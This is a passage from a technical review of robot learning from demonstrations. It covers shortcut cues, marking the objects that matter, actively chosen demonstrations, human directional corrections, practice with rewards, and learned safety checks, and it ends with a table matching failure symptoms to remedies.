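On the real robot, the policy had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went left, and a green cup without the towel always went right. The real-robot result is striking, but it comes from a single training run. Two of the three π0.5 runs improved, but the third still followed the cue about 90% of the time, a difference the averages don't show.

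The method needs a task label for each recording and a suitable $w$ for each policy. Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ partly by looking at success with swapped cues, which a developer can do only after finding the shortcut. They reused the values from simulation on the real robot, so developers may not need to repeat the search for every robot.

They also found a way to predict the problem without running the robot. They measured whether the policy's internal activity in a swapped scene was closer to its average activity in the familiar scene with the same instruction or in the familiar scene with the same cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, this measure ranked the policies in much the same order as their behaviour did.

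Task scrubbing wouldn't help with the coaster. If every clip has the instruction "put the cup on the coaster", there is only one task and the classifier has nothing to predict. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks, so the effect of task scrubbing on a policy with hundreds of tasks is unknown.

### Marking what matters

A person doing a task usually knows which objects matter, so a developer can ask. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, begin with a simple argument for why the robot can't work this out from correlated observations. Suppose that each row of a matrix $Z$ holds what the robot observed at one moment, and that the teacher's actions are $U=ZW^*$, where $W^*$ holds the true weight of each observation. If two observations always change together, there is some nonzero $V$ for which $ZV=0$, and therefore

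$$Z(W^*+V)=ZW^*+ZV=U.$$

The wrong weights $W^*+V$ fit the demonstrations perfectly.

For example, suppose a bowl always stands beside the cup, so that whenever the cup is 10 cm to the right of its usual place, the bowl is too. The teacher reaches for the cup, which means a weight of 1 on the cup's position and 0 on the bowl's. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup wouldn't distinguish the two sets. If someone then moves the cup 10 cm and leaves the bowl where it was, a robot with the second set of weights will reach 5 cm short.

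The argument is exact only if the cup and bowl always move together. If the bowl is occasionally out of place, one set of weights fits best, but a few slightly noisy demonstrations won't determine it well.

CIVIL lets the teacher supply the missing information:

1. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and a camera measures where they are.
2. While steering the robot through the task, the teacher says things like "pick up the cup".
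3. Software finds the marked and named objects, blacks out the rest of each image and paints over the markers.
4. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal description of the scene has to reproduce the markers' positions.
5. Another network learns to produce the same description from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech afterwards.

Ten people tried this with a robot that had to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech or about eleven without. Dai and colleagues trained policies on seven minutes' worth of each kind of data. Despite having fewer demonstrations, the policy trained with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary imitation. The participants found the markers and speech easy to use, but eight of the ten had interacted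 with robots before.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from identifying the goal. The cup always started in the same place, yet the ordinary policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The clutter on the table may have interfered with the ordinary policy, but marker positions also help a robot aim its gripper when the goal is already clear.

One of the simulated tests has a similar complication. In the training demonstrations, a red block appeared only at the sides of a table. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on an equal amount of extra data from randomly arranged scenes, which gave the block's position without any demonstrated action. Such data are easy to collect because nobody has to perform the task,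 but they make it hard to attribute CIVIL's success to the markers alone.

Markers could put the laptop at greater risk. If the teacher marks the cup and coaster but forgets the laptop, CIVIL blacks the laptop out of the training images, so the robot can't learn to avoid it. Marking the laptop would keep it in view, but the demonstrations would still have to show the cup going around it. The teachers in Dai and colleagues' study steered a robot, so nobody knows yet how well this works when people mark a desk and film themselves.

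### Asking for a particular demonstration

A marker doesn't say how close to the laptop the cup may go. The person can show this by carrying the cup past it again, and a developer can choose the start and end points that would reveal most. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point together with how uncertain it is. Their method repeats these steps:

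1. Use the KKT conditions to find where the existing paths pressed against a limit.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to those places and draw several possible boundaries that agree with them.
3. On each possible boundary, find the point where the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path should press against the boundary there.
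5. Collect the new demonstrations and fit the model again.

If every clip so far shows the cup passing in front of the laptop, the model's estimate of the back edge will be the least certain. The method might then prompt for a delivery from just left of the back edge to just right of it.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, and measured how often each approach correctly classified a point as permitted or forbidden. With a simulated wheeled vehicle, on the shape that random choice handled worst, accuracy was 99.56%, compared with 94.92% for random choice. With a simulated quadcopter, it was 99.19%, compared with 94.23%. Errors fell by factors of about 12 and 7, and the remaining errors were mostly near the boundary. In several easier tests, the difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

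The comparison doesn't establish how many demonstrations the method saves. The demonstrations were also computed paths, without the wobbling or unnecessary clearance of a real person's movements. Qiu and colleagues' KCL can learn limits from depth video, but it has to use whatever demonstrations it is given. A developer could try combining the two methods, though errors in the extracted positions would then affect which demonstration is selected next.

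The same idea could help with limits that ordinary footage doesn't show. If nobody in the videos tilts the cup by more than 5 degrees, a developer could ask someone to put it at the back of a low cupboard, where it is hard to keep level. This would take the person a few minutes, and may provide more information about tilting than a thousand deliveries in which the cup is easy to keep level.

### Correcting the robot as it moves

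Many people would struggle to say how far a cup should stay from a laptop but would notice at once if a robot brought it too close, so they can supply this information by correcting the robot as it moves. Earlier methods mostly treated a push on the robot as evidence about the person's reward. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses such corrections to learn a constraint.

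Their robot plans a short way ahead, performs the first action and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control (MPC). It already knows the task but has to learn the limit. The person gives only a direction, such as "left", and the size of the push doesn't count. Each plan minimises

$$B=J-\gamma\ln(-g),$$

where $J$ is the cost of the path, $g$ is negative while the path is within the limit, and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the robot is. The second term grows without bound as the path approaches the limit. The method assumes that a correction points, on average, towards a lower $B$ under the person's own limit, and that people step in before the robot has broken it.

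Suppose the unknown limit is a minimum distance from the laptop, somewhere between 0 and 40 cm, and the robot cautiously keeps the cup 5 cm outside whatever limit it assumes. It first guesses 20 cm, the middle of the range, so it carries the cup 25 cm from the laptop. The person pushes it further away. The real limit must then be at least 20 cm, because 25 cm would have been far enough for a smaller one. It must also be less than 25 cm, because the cup hadn't yet broken it. One push has narrowed the range from 40 cm to 5 cm. The robot's next guess is 22.5 cm, and a push back towards the laptop would leave a range of 20 to 22.5 cm.

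Real limits usually take several numbers to describe, so the possible limits form a space with that many dimensions. Each correction removes part of this space, and which part it removes depends on the robot's current guess. Xie and colleagues place the guess at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining space. They prove that with $r$ numbers to learn, each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume. Reducing the space to a thousandth of its original volume therefore takes at most 31 corrections with five numbers and at most 135 with 20.

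The method can also detect that the true limit was never among the candidates, because the guesses then move towards the edge of the original space and stay there. This warning is useful, since many methods would return the best of the wrong candidates.

Fifteen people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials on each task, with about 16 corrections per success. They also taught a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, and succeeded in 84% of trials with about seven corrections. The researchers counted a pouring trial as successful if more than 50 g of water reached the sink. The person had approved the motion beforehand, but a trial could still have passed if the robot also spilled water beside the sink.

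Wrong corrections caused most of the failures. A push in the wrong direction can remove the true limit from the space, and no later correction restores it. The robot also learned only the limits it came near. All of the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it learned the top edge but not the bottom one. It would probably hit the bottom edge on the way to a lower target.

Later work extracts more information from each intervention. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm and trained scoring models on two assumptions: that people prefer the corrected path to the robot's plan, and that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until they step in. The corrected paths were the best single source for inferring the goal. The behaviour before the intervention was better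 for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. A robot could use this prediction to slow down before anyone has to push it, but the researchers haven't yet used the scores to control one.

A person can also correct a robot by changing the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses these changes, in addition to pushes, as information about the reward. This could make the reason for a correction clearer. Someone who pushes the cup to the left might be worried about the laptop, a plant or the edge of the desk, but if they pick up the laptop instead, it is much clearer that they are worried about the laptop.

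### Letting the robot practise

When a robot learns through practice, it does most of the work itself. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) combines practice with human corrections. The corrections determine when the robot may adjust its movements and in which directions, and the task reward determines the adjustment itself. This keeps the robot's adjustments close to changes that a person has found useful. However, a wrong reward could still lead the robot to make a bad adjustment in a permitted direction.

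The gains from practice can be large. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction roughly doubled success. It requires relatively little human effort because it relies on models trained on human video.

Practice improves skill, but it corrects a wrong goal only if the success signal is correct and the practice scenes make the wrong goal fail. If a robot has learned to take the cup to the right, practice won't correct this while the coaster stays on the right. If someone moves the coaster to the left in one attempt out of five, going right gets at most 80% of the available reward, while looking for the coaster can get all of it. But moving the coaster doesn't help if the signal accepts a cup anywhere at the right-hand end, because going right still gets the full reward. Training the reward on failed attempts makes this kind of error in the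 signal less likely.

Practising on a real robot can also break things. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, let a robot adapt a single video of a person while checking each movement before making it. The video is filmed from the robot's position, with depth. The system works as follows:

1. Tracking models and a vision-language model divide the video into segments that each produce one change, such as an open drawer.
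2. The robot converts the person's movements into its own frame of reference and samples similar movements around them.
3. A set of networks estimates how likely each movement is to cause various kinds of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip.
4. The robot performs the movement with the lowest estimated risk, and a vision-language model checks whether the segment's goal has been reached.
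5. If no movement looks safe, the robot backs up and tries something else, including a different grasp.

The overall risk of a movement is the highest of the separate estimates. For example, a movement with a 2% risk of collision, a 30% risk of excessive force and a 5% risk of losing the grip has an overall risk of 30%. The networks learned these risks in simulation, so the robot didn't have to cause real accidents. Bahety and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods on seven tasks, including filling a pot and putting an item in a drawer.

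These checks cover general dangers, but the person's own limits may be different. Carrying coffee above a laptop involves no collision, excessive force or lost grip. Starting from the person's detour helps the robot, but none of the checks would stop it from drifting over the keyboard as it tries variations. The vision-language model is another weak point because it both interprets the video and judges success. If it describes the goal as "cup at the right-hand end of the desk", it will probably also approve a cup that misses the coaster.

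### Choosing a remedy

When several remedies might fix a failure, it usually makes sense to start with the one that requires the least from the person. If the cause is uncertain, tests to distinguish between a wrong reward, a wrong goal and a missing skill should come before any remedy.

| Symptom | Remedy | What a person has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows the camera angle or background instead of the instruction | Task scrubbing, or new clips with the cues swapped | Task labels, or the new clips |
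| It reaches for the cup's usual place beside the bowl after the cup has moved | Markers and speech | The name or position of everything that matters, including things to avoid |
| It avoids the laptop, but nobody knows how close it may safely go | A demonstration with a chosen start and goal | A few more deliveries |
| It comes too close to the laptop or tilts the cup too far | Directional corrections | Attention, and pushes in the right direction |
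| It heads for the coaster but drops the cup | Practice | A reliable success signal |
| Its reward rises during practice, but the cup ends up in the wrong place | A corrected reward, then practice with the coaster in different places | Scored examples of failures, and a rearranged desk |
| It might damage something while adapting a video | Learned safety estimates, plus a separate rule about the laptop | The rule |
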